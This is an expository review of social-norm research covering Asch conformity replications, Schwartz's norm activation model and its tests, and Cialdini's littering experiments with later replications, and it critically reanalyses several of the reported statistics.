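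Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, closely replicated Asch's experiment with a sample of 210. They placed one subject with five confederates and found an error rate of 33%, close to Asch's. The smaller majority should not have mattered much, since Asch found little difference between majorities of four and nine. They also noted that fewer of the earlier studies had used samples from outside the United States, and that replications had become less common after the first 40 years. Ušto and colleagues had found a rate of 35.4% in Bosnia and Herzegovina in 2019, according to *Studies of independence and conformity*, FORRT's record of replications of Asch's monograph. These results show that the effect is not limited to Americans of the 1950s, but not whether Americans now conform less.

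Franzen and Mader also paid some subjects, chosen at random, for correct answers. The paid subjects had an error rate of 25%, compared with 33% for the unpaid subjects. A person who believes the majority has no reason to switch answers for money, so the difference suggests that some unpaid subjects knowingly gave wrong answers. Payment could also have made people look more carefully. The remaining errors could come from belief, or from people who cared more about fitting in than about the money. In PsyPost's *Skeptical scientists revisit Solomon Asch's classic conformity experiments* (2023), Franzen and Mader point out that the payments were small and that larger ones might reduce conformity further.

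Deutsch and Gerard's prize also rewarded accuracy but had the opposite effect, probably because their students shared it with the people they were contradicting. Paying people for their own correct answers makes conformity costly without adding any obligation to the group, whereas a joint prize gives them teammates to let down.

Franzen and Mader also tested political opinions, where subjects could not check the answer by looking, and found a conformity rate of 38%. They measured intelligence, self-esteem, the need for social approval and the Big Five personality traits, and of these only openness, a Big Five trait, was convincingly related to conformity. The lack of a clear link with the need for approval is surprising if fear of disapproval drives much of the effect, though a general questionnaire may not accurately measure how much someone minds being the only person in a particular group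 to disagree.

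## Schwartz's model of helping and its tests

Some of Asch's subjects reported what they saw because they felt obliged to be honest, despite thinking the group was probably right. Starting in 1968, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz studied when such a feeling of obligation leads people to act, particularly to help a stranger when helping requires some sacrifice. His theory, the *norm activation model*, was partly a reply to critics who thought norms could not explain helping.

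In 1970 John Darley and Bibb Latané made the familiar complaint that norms of helping are too vague and contradictory to explain anything except after the fact. In their own experiments, students in separate rooms heard over an intercom what sounded like another student having a seizure, and they were slower to help if they believed that others were listening too. Presumably nearly all of them thought that people should help someone having a seizure, so that shared norm can't explain why some students went to help and others didn't.

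Schwartz replied in *Normative explanations of helping behavior* (1973). He explained helping by each person's own norm about a particular act, rather than by a general norm that a whole society supposedly shares. A researcher can measure this personal norm before asking for help. Schwartz also specified when it should affect behaviour. Together, these changes made the theory testable. It would be false if, under the conditions he specified, people who feel strongly obliged to give blood gave no more often than people who feel no obligation.

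### From need to action

In Schwartz's model, which he set out most fully in 1977, a person goes through several steps before helping:

1. She notices that somebody is in need.
2. She sees that some action would relieve the need, and that she is able to take it.
3. She accepts some responsibility for taking it.
4. Her personal norms come to bear on the situation, and she feels an obligation to act.
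5. She weighs the costs of helping against the costs of not helping.
6. If the costs pull in different directions, she may look for a way out of the obligation. She can deny that the need is serious, that she is responsible, or that her norm fits the case. She then goes back through the earlier steps with this new view of the situation.
7. She helps or doesn't.

*Norm activation* covers the first four steps. A person may have held the norm for years or may work it out on the spot from more general values. The costs in the fifth step include time, money, pain, other people's disapproval, and the guilt of breaking one's own norm. Injunctive norms therefore enter the model through disapproval, as one cost among several, and the main motive is internal. Schwartz (1975) argued in *The Justice of Need and the Activation of Humanitarian Norms* that people do give up their own resources for others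 without hoping for outside reward.

Suppose Margaret, an office clerk, receives a letter asking her to join a list of potential bone marrow donors. She reads that patients with leukaemia will die without a transplant (need). She also learns that marrow from a matching stranger can save them, and she is young and healthy (an effective action and the ability to take it). Matches are rare, so if she is one, there may be nobody else (responsibility). Margaret believes that a person who can save a life at moderate cost ought to do it, and now feels that this applies to her (obligation). She thinks about the operation and the days off work, and decides that the guilt of ignoring the letter would be worse (costs). She has no reason to look for a way out, so she signs the form.

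The same letter could also lead her to refuse. She feels obliged to help, but she is frightened of hospitals and can't easily take time off. Neither helping nor refusing looks good, so she reconsiders. She thinks that perhaps the doctors have other treatments (denying the need). She tells herself that thousands of people must have received the letter, and that some of them have more time than she does (denying responsibility). She also decides that people should help their neighbours but have no duty to give part of their bodies to a stranger (denying that the norm fits). By now she feels much less obliged, and she throws the letter away without much guilt.

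Her colleague Joan throws the letter away after reading one line. Joan never felt any obligation, so she had nothing to deny, though an observer would see both women do the same thing. The model's many steps let it distinguish these cases, but they also let Schwartz explain almost any refusal afterwards, which is what Darley and Latané had complained about. The tests are therefore informative only if the researcher measures or changes one of the steps before the person decides.

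### Personal norms as predictors

In *Words, deeds and the perception of consequences and responsibility in action situations* (1968), Schwartz tested the model on 118 male college students. He measured how readily each man recognised how his behaviour affected other people's welfare, and how readily he ascribed responsibility to himself. He then grouped the men by how likely their norms were to be activated, and correlated norms with behaviour within each group. On a summary index, the correlation was .02 in the group least likely to have their norms activated and .58 in the group most likely to.

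A correlation of .58 means that differences in the men's norms accounted for about a third of the differences in their behaviour, which is a lot for this kind of research. At .02, a man's norms were practically useless for predicting what he would do. If Schwartz had calculated a single correlation for all 118 men, it would have fallen between these two values, and he might have concluded, like the critics, that norms don't matter very much.

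The 1973 test is closer to Margaret's case. Schwartz mailed women a questionnaire that measured their personal norms about donating marrow to a stranger and their tendency to accept or deny responsibility. Three months later, 132 of them received a letter from an apparently unrelated source, asking them to join a pool of potential donors. Personal norms had a substantial effect on volunteering among women who tended to accept responsibility, but no effect among those who tended to deny it. The women's earlier intentions to donate, attitudes towards transplants and social background did not improve the prediction.

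Schwartz recorded the women's norms three months before they decided, which is a good answer to the charge that norms explain behaviour only after the fact. Because the request came from a separate source, the women were also less likely to have volunteered to look consistent to the person who had questioned them. The questionnaire itself may still have had an effect. Few people have a settled view on giving marrow to strangers, and some of the women may have formed one only because Schwartz asked.

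In *Explanations of the Moderating Effect of Responsibility Denial* (1980), Schwartz and Judith Howard compared three possible reasons why people who deny responsibility don't follow their norms. Deniers might lack internalised values. They might not think carefully about their values, so their questionnaire answers would mean little. Or they might have real norms and deny responsibility to defend against the guilt of breaking them.

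*Morality and Prosocial Behavior* (De Groot and Steg, 2009) describes the test, in which 141 students could volunteer time to read to blind children. Students who tended to deny responsibility volunteered little time whatever their norms, while the others acted in line with theirs. Norms also predicted volunteering better among students whose values were stable, but this effect was independent of denial, so the deniers weren't just people with unstable values. Schwartz and Howard rejected the first two explanations in favour of the defensive one. However, their scale measures a general tendency to deny responsibility, which is only indirect evidence of what someone thinks when turning down a request.

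Schwartz admitted in 1977 that the research supporting the central claim had shown associations between norms and behaviour, not causal relations. He still thought the associations were partly causal, because they appear mainly in people whose personality favours norm activation and disappear in people inclined to deny responsibility. A rival explanation is that some people like to appear generous, and so both claim strong norms and volunteer. That would explain a correlation across the whole sample, but not why it disappears among people who tend to deny responsibility, unless few of them want to appear generous. Schwartz's argument makes a causal effect more plausible, but a better rival explanation that no one has thought of could still account for the pattern.

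### Changing the appeal

Researchers can get better evidence of causation by changing the situation. In his 1970 field experiment on marrow donation, Schwartz varied how strongly the appeal stressed the consequences for patients and the volunteer's own responsibility. He also set the odds of having to donate at either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 25. Under his model, stressing consequences and responsibility should help to activate norms, and higher odds should encourage people to neutralise them.

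More people volunteered when the appeal stressed their responsibility. Stressing the consequences also increased volunteering when the odds were 1 in 1,000, but when the odds were 1 in 25, the appeals that stressed the consequences most produced the lowest rate of volunteering. The odds by themselves made no difference, contrary to what Schwartz expected.

Schwartz attributed the drop to *reactance*, which is resistance to a perceived attempt to take away one's freedom to choose. A vivid description of dying patients may seem fair when the request is almost symbolic, but manipulative when agreeing could really lead to surgery. The explanation is plausible, but he arrived at it after seeing the result. Neutralisation would have explained the drop about as well, since people who feel strongly obliged to do something demanding have the most reason to look for a way out of the obligation.

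The overall rate of volunteering was very high, which Schwartz attributed to "the momentum of compliance", people's tendency to keep saying yes once they have started. If he was right, some people volunteered because they found it awkward to stop, and the high rate is a poor measure of how strong their norms were.

*Awareness of interpersonal consequences, responsibility denial, and volunteering* (Schwartz, 1974) reports an experiment in which callers telephoned 70 female undergraduates and asked them to help raise money for Head Start, an American programme for preschool children from poor families. The women had already completed personality scales. They helped more when the caller made the consequences salient. When the caller didn't, women who tend to think about consequences unprompted helped more than the others. Women who accepted responsibility for their own actions also helped more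 than those who denied it. Schwartz had predicted all three results.

However, many of the women who were already highly aware of consequences refused when the caller stressed those consequences. Schwartz again discussed this in terms of reactance, and suggested that people have a threshold above which pressure backfires. Raising money over the telephone carries none of the physical risk of giving marrow, so this second reversal is harder to explain by fear of what helping would involve, which somewhat favours reactance. The result also complicates Schwartz's first step, because drawing attention to need helps only up to a point, and that point seems to be lower for people who would have noticed the need anyway.

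Schwartz and Clausen (1970), in *Responsibility, norms, and helping in an emergency*, tested the bystander effect by repeating the seizure experiment with 179 undergraduates. Women, but not men, were slower to help when other bystanders were present, and women were slower still when a bystander had medical training. Both effects were particularly strong among women inclined to accept excuses for denying responsibility. People helped faster and more directly if they had information about what to do.

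This fits the model well. A student can hold other bystanders responsible, and if one of them has medical training, she also has a reason to think her own help isn't needed. With a trained bystander present, students were also more likely to report the emergency and less likely to go to the victim themselves, which is roughly what a person should do if she feels responsible but less able than somebody else.

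Schwartz and Clausen analyzed the norms that apply to men and women in an emergency and predicted that the two would differ. But a theory of personal norms should need a subject's sex only to guess which norms that person holds. The result also doesn't show that the women who hurried acted out of obligation. Anyone who thinks nobody else will help has a reason to hurry, whether she feels obliged or just wants the victim to survive.

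### Two readings of the model

Later researchers reduced Schwartz's steps to three variables they could measure with a questionnaire. *Awareness of consequences* is knowing that other people, or things one values, will be harmed if one doesn't act. *Ascription of responsibility* is feeling responsible for those consequences. The third variable is the personal norm. Researchers disagree about how the three are related.

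On the *moderator* reading, awareness and responsibility determine how much effect a personal norm has. One can write this as an equation, where *N* is the strength of the norm and *R* is responsibility:

helping = *a* + *bN* + *cR* + *d*(*N* × *R*)

The effect of the norm is then *b* + *dR*, and the moderator reading predicts that *d* is positive. A woman may hold a strong norm about donating marrow and not act on it because she doesn't feel responsible. Schwartz's results from 1968, 1973 and 1980 have this form. De Groot and Steg also cite Hopper and Nielsen, who found that norms were associated with recycling only among people who were highly aware of the consequences.

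On the *mediator* reading, awareness leads people to feel responsible, responsibility leads them to feel obliged, and the obligation leads them to act. A woman who doesn't feel responsible for leukaemia patients never forms a strong norm to help them. De Groot and Steg cite a study of 246 university alumni in which awareness and responsibility affected donations only through a feeling of obligation to give.

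In 1999, Paul Stern and his colleagues extended Schwartz's model into a broader account of environmental behaviour, the *value-belief-norm theory*. It starts with a person's values, which may centre on other people, the natural world or her own interests. These shape her general beliefs about how far humans can disturb nature, which in turn affect how aware she is of particular threats. Awareness influences her sense of responsibility, which influences her personal norms and then her actions, including protest, support for policies and choices about what to buy. Stern treats responsibility as a belief that one can do something useful about the threat, rather than a feeling of having caused it. In 2000, he also allowed for each step to affect later ones directly as well as through the next step.

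De Groot and Steg think the difference matters for policy. If the chain is right, a government that wants people to drive less should begin by convincing them that driving causes problems. If awareness and responsibility only moderate the effect of norms, it may be enough to make people feel more responsible.

Part of the disagreement is probably about what "personal norm" refers to. Schwartz's model contains both a norm that a person holds over time and the obligation she feels once something activates it. If researchers measure the standing norm in advance, it should have an effect only when activated, which is moderation. If they instead ask how obliged people feel about an issue already on their minds, they are measuring the result of activation, to which people's awareness and sense of responsibility should have contributed. Both accounts could be true of the same people.

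Two earlier studies had tested both readings and reached different conclusions. Osterhus studied 1,128 households and found that awareness influenced whether they joined an energy-saving programme through personal norms, but that responsibility moderated the effect of those norms. De Ruyter and Wetzels studied football fans who could buy shares to save their club from bankruptcy and found support only for the chain, although they had not measured awareness.

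### Five surveys

De Groot and Steg compared the two readings in five surveys, mostly in the Dutch city of Groningen. The surveys about energy and cars asked whether people felt jointly responsible for the problem. Those about air pollution and a planned site where drug users would collect methadone asked whether protest was useful. The blood donation survey mostly asked whether giving blood was useful.

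To test whether responsibility affects the outcome through the personal norm, De Groot and Steg first measured how strongly responsibility was associated with the outcome, then added the norm as a second predictor. If responsibility works through the norm, its coefficient should shrink when the norm is added. The coefficients in the table are standardised, so .40 means that people one standard deviation higher in responsibility were on average 0.40 standard deviations higher on the outcome.

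| Outcome | People | Responsibility alone | Responsibility with norm added | Variance explained by norm alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting energy policies | 112 | .40 | .17 (not significant) | 28% |
| Accepting a doubling of car costs | 490 | .20 | Not significant | 26% |
| Acting against air pollution | 188 | .47 | .14 | 42% |
| Demonstrating against a methadone point | 103 | .72 | .42 | 61% |
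| Intending to give blood | 327 | .53 | .19 | 40% |
| Registering as a blood donor | 327 | .38 | .16 | 19% |

The coefficient for responsibility shrank in every row, as the chain predicts, though by very different amounts. In the methadone survey, more than half of it remained. De Groot and Steg also tested the earlier part of the chain, from awareness through responsibility to the norm. For energy, the link between awareness and the norm fell from .39 to .16 after they controlled for responsibility. For cars it fell only from .63 to .52, so most of the connection between knowing that cars do harm and feeling obliged to drive less was not explained by feeling responsible for the harm. Stern's looser version of the chain, which allows direct links, fits these results better than a strict sequence.

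The evidence for the moderator reading was weak. Three of the five surveys gave it some support, but the interaction between norms and awareness or responsibility explained only about 1% of the differences between people, and 3% in one case. In the surveys on cars and the methadone point, the interaction was also the opposite of what Schwartz predicted. Norms were more closely associated with willingness to demonstrate among people who were less aware of the problems a methadone point might bring (.85, against .50 among the more aware). Only the result for registration as a blood donor matched Schwartz's prediction, and it just missed the usual threshold for significance.

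De Groot and Steg suggest that people may have felt pushed by all the questions about morality and resisted. Schwartz had proposed the same explanation for his own reversals, which he called a "boomerang effect". But De Groot and Steg add that the blood donation survey asked similar questions and produced no reversal. The result for the methadone point may have a simpler explanation. The awareness questions asked whether the methadone point would bring violence and crime to the neighbourhood. People who expect that have a selfish reason to demonstrate and may do so whether or not they feel obliged, so their norms would make less difference.

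The methadone survey is an odd test of a theory of altruism, since the drug users who needed the methadone would presumably have seen the protest as harmful. Still, personal norms predicted willingness to protest better than they predicted anything else in the five surveys. De Groot and Steg suggest that norms have more influence over small, local problems than over national and global ones. Another possible explanation is that people find it easy to feel morally obliged to do what they already want to do.

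I would not conclude from these surveys that Schwartz was wrong about moderation.

Interactions are hard to detect in surveys, as De Groot and Steg acknowledge. The methods also differ in a way that favours the chain. In 1973 Schwartz measured the women's norms three months before they received a request. In the Dutch surveys, people reported their norms and intentions on the same questionnaire, so the norms were probably already active.

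### What self-reports leave open

If responsibility affects intentions only through norms, the correlation between responsibility and intentions should equal the correlation between responsibility and norms multiplied by the correlation between norms and intentions. The same equation should hold if intentions shape norms and norms shape the sense of responsibility, so researchers cannot determine the direction of influence from these three correlations alone.

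The reverse direction is also plausible. De Groot and Steg mention Daryl Bem's theory that people infer their beliefs partly from their own behaviour, and Jonathan Haidt's argument that moral reasoning often follows a judgement rather than producing it. For example, a student who has decided not to give blood because she hates needles may then conclude that one more donor would make little difference and that she has no duty to donate.

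Some of the questions also overlap. One item measured the personal norm by asking whether people would feel guilty if others demonstrated against the methadone point while they did nothing. Another asked whether they were willing to demonstrate. Somebody eager to protest will probably agree with both, in which case the high correlation reflects one attitude measured twice. People who want to look good may also exaggerate both their norms and their intentions, which would raise the correlation too.

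Personal norms explained 40% of the differences in students' intentions to give blood, but only 19% of the differences in whether they would register to do so. Registering required students to leave a name and address, but it still fell well short of giving blood.

Experiments can settle part of the question about the direction of causation. *Explaining prosocial intentions* (2010) reports a series of experiments in the Netherlands on awareness of a problem, responsibility for it and the belief that one can do something about it. All three were important in developing personal norms and intentions to help, for both social and environmental problems. Each person received a randomly chosen version of the situation, so earlier intentions can't easily explain the differences between groups.

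This evidence supports the first part of the chain better than the last. If a description of a problem makes people feel more obliged and more willing to act, the obligation may have produced the willingness, or the description may have produced each separately. To tell which, a researcher would have to change the obligation without changing awareness or responsibility, which is difficult if people feel obliged largely because of what they know and what they think they are responsible for. These experiments also mainly measured intentions, whereas Darley and Latané had asked why people who agree that they should help so often don't.

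## Littering experiments that separate the two kinds of norm

Schwartz thought that people who accept a norm may fail to act on it because they deny that they are responsible. Cialdini and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation, that these people may not be thinking about the norm. According to their focus theory, a norm changes behaviour only when it is salient, meaning that people are paying attention to it as they act. If the descriptive and injunctive norms in a place favour different acts, the theory predicts that people will follow whichever norm is salient.

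Littering is a good behaviour for testing this theory. Most people disapprove of it wherever they are, so the injunctive norm stays roughly constant while experimenters change the apparent descriptive norm by adding or removing litter. They can also watch whether people litter instead of having to ask them.

Researchers already knew that people litter more in littered places than in clean ones. This may be because the litter shows them what most people do there. But they may just be imitating earlier litterers, or they may think one more piece of paper does little harm to a place that is already dirty. Cialdini and colleagues needed a situation in which these explanations lead to different predictions.

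Focus theory predicts that a woman walking through a spotless parking garage becomes less likely to litter if she sees a stranger drop a handbill. The falling paper makes her look at the floor, where she sees that nobody else has littered. In a filthy garage, the same glance would show her that many people litter there, so she should litter more. Two other explanations predict that she would litter more even in the spotless garage. If people imitate what they see, she should copy the stranger, particularly as nobody tells him off. If people mainly worry about damage, she should worry less because the floor is no longer spotless.

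### A stranger drops a handbill

The first of the five 1990 studies tested this on 139 people returning to their cars in a hospital parking garage. The experimenters either cleaned the floor or covered it with handbills, sweet wrappers, cigarette butts and paper cups. As each person came out of the lift, an accomplice walked towards them and either dropped a handbill or simply passed by. Each driver found a handbill about road safety under the windscreen wiper, partly blocking the view. The garage had no bins, so drivers had to take the handbill away or drop it. The table gives the share who dropped it.

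| | Stranger walked past | Stranger dropped a handbill |
|---|---|---|
| Clean garage | 14% | 6% |
| Littered garage | 32% | 54% |

Both changes went in the direction focus theory predicts, but neither was statistically significant by itself. In the clean garage, 7 of 50 people littered in the first group and 2 of 31 in the second, so two more litterers in the second group would have nearly closed the gap. Cialdini and colleagues attributed the lack of significance there to a floor effect, because when only 14% of people litter to begin with, the rate has little room to fall.

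They relied instead on the interaction (the difference between the two changes), which they reported as highly significant. However, their test seems to have also counted the large overall difference between clean and littered garages, which the rival explanations predict too. An ordinary interaction test on the same counts (11 of 34 and 13 of 24 in the littered garage) gives a p-value of about .06, which is suggestive but much weaker than the published figure.

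### One piece of litter

If the dropped handbill worked by drawing attention to a clean floor, a handbill already lying there should have the same effect. The second study tested this at an amusement park, where an accomplice gave handbills for an evening show to 358 visitors just before they turned a corner onto a path about 55 metres long. The path had no bins and no exits except at its ends, and the experimenters had left 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 handbills on it.

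Cialdini and colleagues predicted that littering would fall and then rise as the number of handbills on a path increased. One handbill would stand out and emphasise how clean the path was, but more would be evidence that people do litter there. The results roughly matched this prediction. On the clean path 18% of people littered, with one handbill 10% did, and the rate then rose to about 40% on the most littered paths.

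Cialdini and colleagues tested for a dip followed by a rise by giving the six conditions the weights −2, −4, −1, 1, 2 and 4, and found that littering followed these weights closely. But a rate that rises in equal steps across the six conditions, with no dip, has a correlation of .92 with the same weights, so it could easily have passed the test. The drop from 18% to 10% was not significant, and Cialdini and colleagues acknowledged that the general rise might explain the result.

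The third study therefore used more people and a more conspicuous piece of litter. In a women's dormitory, 484 residents found a flier in their mailboxes. The floor in front of the mailboxes was either clean, bare except for the hollowed-out end of a watermelon, or covered in litter that included the watermelon. The women littered 10.7% of the time when the floor was clean, 3.6% when it held only the watermelon and 26.7% when it was covered in litter. This time, both the drop and the rise were significant.

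Of the first three studies, only this one showed a significant drop in littering, so the surprising claim that litter can reduce littering depends heavily on it. A watermelon rind is also an odd thing to find in a lobby. Some residents may have thought about whoever would have to pick it up, or felt disgusted with the person who left it, without considering how clean the rest of the floor was.

Cialdini and colleagues concede that a single piece of litter may have reminded people that society objects to littering. If so, the first three studies would still show that salience matters, but the drop in littering would be due to the injunctive norm instead of the descriptive one. Results from the littered garage in the first study are some evidence against this. If the dropped handbill had mainly reminded people of disapproval, they should have littered less in that garage too. They littered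 more, though the difference was not significant.

### Swept litter and related norms

The idea for the fourth study came from an accident during the first. One day, the wind blew the litter in the garage into a neat line against a wall, as if somebody had swept it. When the accomplice dropped a handbill there, almost nobody littered, though most people in the same condition had littered on earlier days. Cialdini and colleagues guessed that drivers took the line as a sign that people disapproved of littering, even though the amount of litter showed that many people did it.

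They tested this with 127 visitors to the hospital garage, where they either scattered the litter or swept it into three large piles.

| | Stranger walked past | Stranger dropped a handbill |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered litter | 33% | 45% |
| Swept litter | 29% | 18% |

After seeing the stranger litter, people littered significantly less among swept litter (5 of 28, or 18%) than among scattered litter (14 of 31, or 45%). When the stranger just walked past, sweeping made little difference (10 of 35, or 29%, against 11 of 33, or 33%), so it seems to have mattered mainly when something drew people's attention to the floor. However, seeing the stranger litter didn't significantly change how often people littered among either scattered or swept litter. Cialdini and colleagues reported a significant interaction, but an ordinary test on these counts gives a p-value of about .17. There is therefore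 fairly good evidence that swept litter affects people who have just seen someone litter, but only weak evidence that attention makes the difference.

Cialdini and colleagues noted that a man who litters beside neatly swept piles also looks worse than one who litters in a mess, so people may have kept their handbills to avoid resembling him. The same objection applies to the clean garage in the first study, so the researchers designed a final study without a litterer.

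This study relied on *priming*, in which thinking about one idea brings related ideas to mind. The experimenters asked one class of students to rate how strong various norms were and another to rate how closely each was related to the norm against littering. They chose three norms of about the same strength that were less and less closely related to littering: recycling, turning off lights and voting. They then left handbills on the cars of 259 library visitors.

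| Message on the handbill | Share who littered it |
|---|---|
| Do not litter | 10% |
| Recycle | 15% |
| Turn off unnecessary lights | 18% |
| Vote | 22% |
| Visit an art museum | 25% |

Littering increased steadily as the messages became less closely related to the norm against it, and this trend was significant. The only significant difference between individual messages was between "do not litter" and the art museum. That difference is weak evidence of priming, because people may simply do what a handbill asks. The recycling message has a similar problem, since people could have kept the handbill to recycle it. The messages about lights and voting give no direct reason to keep a piece of paper, so comparing them is more useful, but the difference between them was small.

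Attention is the central explanation in all five studies, but the experimenters did not measure it. In the first study, a second accomplice checked whether people glanced at the floor when the handbill fell, and the experimenters kept only the 93% who seemed to have noticed. A glance does not show what a person was thinking. Cialdini and colleagues say that detailed checks would have been impractical in these settings, and that the evidence is clearest for injunctive norms, especially in the last two studies.

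### Carrying a norm to another place

Reno, Cialdini and Kallgren (1993), in *The Transsituational Influence of Social Norms*, looked for a stronger way to make the injunctive norm salient. A stranger walked towards people returning to a library car park and picked up a littered fast-food bag, which suggests disapproval of whoever dropped it. In the other conditions, the stranger threw a bag down or just walked past. The first experiment involved 173 people, who again found handbills on their cars.

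| | Walked past | Threw down a bag | Picked up a bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean car park | 37% | 11% | 7% |
| Littered car park | 38% | 30% | 4% |

The fall from 37% to 11% in the clean car park is some of the best evidence against simple imitation. It is much larger than the fall in the 1990 garage, where few people had littered to begin with. But Reno and colleagues tested it only in combination with the fall to 7%, so the statistical significance can't be attributed to the thrown bag alone. Picking up the bag reduced littering even in the dirty car park, where a descriptive norm would be expected to encourage it.

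In the littered car park, littering did not increase when a stranger threw down a bag, although it had in the 1990 study when a stranger dropped a handbill. Reno and colleagues suggested that people learned less from the bag about what to do with a handbill. But if it matters whether the stranger drops the same kind of object, people are attending to what the stranger does as well as to the floor, which brings the explanation closer to imitation. It is also unclear why the bag had such a strong effect in the clean car park, where it was just as different from a handbill.

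People who saw the stranger walk past littered about equally often in the clean and dirty car parks. Focus theory predicts this if a norm has no effect until it becomes salient. In the 1990 garage, however, people in the same situation had littered more on the dirty floor. Cialdini and colleagues had expected this because they thought people are usually at least slightly aware of the norms around them. Both results fit the theory only if people's awareness differed between the two places, and checking that would require measuring salience.

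The other two experiments tested whether a norm's effect carries over from one place to another. A descriptive norm concerns what people do in a particular place, so its influence should fade when they leave. An injunctive norm against littering applies almost everywhere in a culture, so it should keep influencing people as long as they have it in mind.

In the second experiment, 137 people met the stranger either in the car park or on a path separated from it by a wall. Of those who saw him pick up a bag, 6.7% littered, compared with 22% of those he only walked past. Where they met him made no significant difference.

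The third experiment, with 131 people, added a condition in which the stranger put his own bag in a nearly full bin. This was meant to draw attention to the fact that people there usually disposed of litter properly. Among people who met him in the car park, 32% littered if he walked past, 17% if he used the bin and 13% if he picked up somebody else's bag. Among those who met him on the path, the figures were 33%, 36% and 0%. Seeing him use the bin apparently reduced littering in the car park only if people saw it there, but seeing him pick up the bag reduced it even if they saw it on the path.

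These results make it harder to argue that people littered less whenever something reminded them of litter, since seeing the stranger use a bin was as much of a reminder on the path as in the car park. But only 40 people met the stranger on the path, so the 0% figure comes from a small group. In the car park, the combined effect of the bin and the pick-up fell just short of statistical significance.

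Reno and colleagues attribute the different effects of binning a bag and picking one up to social sanctions. A man who bins his own bag shows that he wouldn't litter, while one who picks up someone else's shows that he objects when others do. Perhaps, though, people admired him for cleaning up after a stranger and would have felt ashamed to litter straight afterwards. That shame could come from their own standards, without their thinking about what others might say.

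To check what the scenes made people think about, Reno and colleagues described them to 70 students. They asked whether each scene focused the students more on how much other people litter or on how much other people approve of littering. When someone in the scene picked up a bag, 91% chose approval. When someone threw a bag on the ground, 70% chose how much people litter, and when someone put it in a bin, 87% did. This supports the intended difference between the scenes, but the students were only imagining the scenes and could not answer "both" or "neither".

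### Personal norms and other ways to focus attention

In 2000, Kallgren, Reno and Cialdini extended the theory to personal norms in *When Norms Do and Do Not Affect Behavior*, which reports three experiments with 552 adults. They tried to focus people on the norm against littering through physical arousal, another person's example and attention to oneself, in both public and private settings. People followed the norm only when one of these had focused them on it.

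In the third experiment, which comes closest to Schwartz's work, how strongly a person held the norm against littering affected behaviour only when the norm was focal. Schwartz found something similar for responsibility, but in focus theory a person can ignore her own norm without denying anything. She may have strong views about litter and still drop a receipt while thinking about her shopping.

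Using several methods makes it less likely that the earlier results depended on some peculiarity of falling handbills. Drawing people's attention to themselves is also a natural way to bring personal norms to mind. Arousal is harder to interpret, because it could alter behaviour in ways unrelated to norms. But in the second experiment, how badly an act violated the norm also mattered only when the norm was focal. This is difficult to explain if the methods merely made people more careful or restrained.

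### A single piece of litter again

Bergquist, Blumenschein and colleagues (2021) reported the first attempt to replicate the most surprising result of the 1990 littering experiments. They ran two field experiments and one online experiment, with 1,798 people in total. They registered their plans for the field experiments in advance, which limited their freedom to choose an analysis after seeing the results.

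People again littered less in clean places than in littered ones. But when one piece of litter was added to a clean place, people littered as much as they did in a fully littered one. This is the opposite of what Cialdini and colleagues found with the handbill and the watermelon, and closer to what we would expect if people were imitating others or were concerned about damage.

The online experiment described in *Replication of Cialdini et al., 1990, Study 3* (Bergquist, Blumenschein and colleagues, 2022) tried to measure what the field studies had assumed. Participants looked at photographs of an amusement park, a student dormitory, a parking garage and a supermarket, each shown clean, with one piece of litter or fully littered. They rated how much each scene made them think of five norms, such as not stealing, helping the elderly and not littering. The norms unrelated to littering helped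 to hide the purpose of the study.

Compared with a clean scene, one piece of litter made the norm against littering more salient and made people think that littering was less common there. Focus theory requires both of these effects, so it does not easily explain why people in the field experiments littered more when there was one piece of litter. The photographs and the field experiments involved different people, so perhaps a piece of litter is less noticeable to someone hurrying past than to someone who has to rate it. It is also possible that people notice a norm and still don't follow it.

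Bergquist and colleagues also found signs that the injunctive norm against littering weakened as litter accumulated. If people infer from litter that others don't mind it much, experimenters who scatter rubbish are changing the perceived injunctive norm as well as the descriptive one. The 1990 studies had treated disapproval of littering as constant from place to place.

Dear-Ferguson (2025), in *Hiding in Plain Sites*, replicated and extended the online experiment using videos of places such as a post office and a park. Litter made the norm more salient than a clean scene did, whether the video showed one piece or a lot. But participants expected more disapproval for littering when there was one piece than when there was a lot. This fits the suggestion that a single piece brings the injunctive norm to mind. Dear-Ferguson measured what people said they would do, which may not predict well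 what they do with an unwanted handbill.

Asking people about their reasons in a questionnaire can't fully settle what held their attention if they often don't know that a norm has influenced them. In the first of Dear-Ferguson's studies, participants did not recognise the descriptive norm's influence on their intentions in any of the four places they saw.

The claim that one piece of litter reduces littering looks doubtful for now. Only the dormitory experiment gave a clearly significant result in its favour, and the preregistered field experiments by Bergquist and colleagues had results in the opposite direction. Those field experiments did not test the effect of watching someone drop litter in a clean place, because the researchers left the litter on the ground for people to find. The 1993 experiment with the thrown bag still supports that effect, and there is stronger evidence that people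 litter less after seeing someone clean up.

### Why dirty places attract more litter

The difference between clean and littered places has held up best, but it is also the result for which it is most important to rule out explanations other than norms. Recycling Magazine's *Disgust drives littering* (2026) reports three studies by the political scientists Jacob Sohlberg and Peter Esaiasson in disadvantaged residential areas of Sweden, Finland and Denmark. They found that dirty waste stations made residents more likely to dispose of their rubbish improperly. If disgust is the cause, as the title suggests, a resident may leave her bag beside the container because she doesn't want to touch the lid, even if she believes that most of her neighbours use the container and disapprove of those who don't.

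Cialdini and colleagues advised anyone who wants to keep a place tidy to clean it often and thoroughly, before litter builds up and people conclude that everyone litters there. *The Power of a Bad Example* (2015) reports a field experiment that complicates this advice. For three months, researchers drastically reduced the frequency of cleaning in a randomly chosen part of a residential area. Some residents copied those who littered, but others began to clean up after themselves. Frequent cleaning removes the evidence that people litter, but it also lets residents rely on somebody else to pick up their rubbish.

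## Field trials of messages about norms

People in the littering experiments could see the litter for themselves, but many behaviours leave no trace in public. A passer-by can't tell how much electricity a household uses, and a hotel guest doesn't know whether the people next door reuse their towels. Most campaigners therefore describe the norm in words, on a sign, in a letter or on a screen.

A written message can describe thousands of people the reader will never meet. It can also express disapproval openly, whereas people in the 1993 littering experiments had to infer it from seeing a stranger pick up a bag. But readers can doubt a claim on a sign more easily than litter they see on the floor. They also know that somebody wrote the sign to influence them, and they may resist, as Schwartz thought some people did when an appeal put too much pressure on them.

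The same message can also move people's beliefs in opposite directions. If a hotel announces that 75% of its guests reuse their towels, a guest who had guessed 50% learns that reuse is more common than she thought, while one who had guessed 90% learns that it is less common.

*A meta-analysis of field-experiments using social norms to promote pro-environmental behaviors* (Bergquist, Nilsson and Schultz, 2019) combined 91 field experiments covering 227,730 people. Norms that experimenters conveyed implicitly had more influence than norms they stated explicitly. This result comes from comparing different experiments, often on different behaviours, so some other difference between the experiments could explain it.

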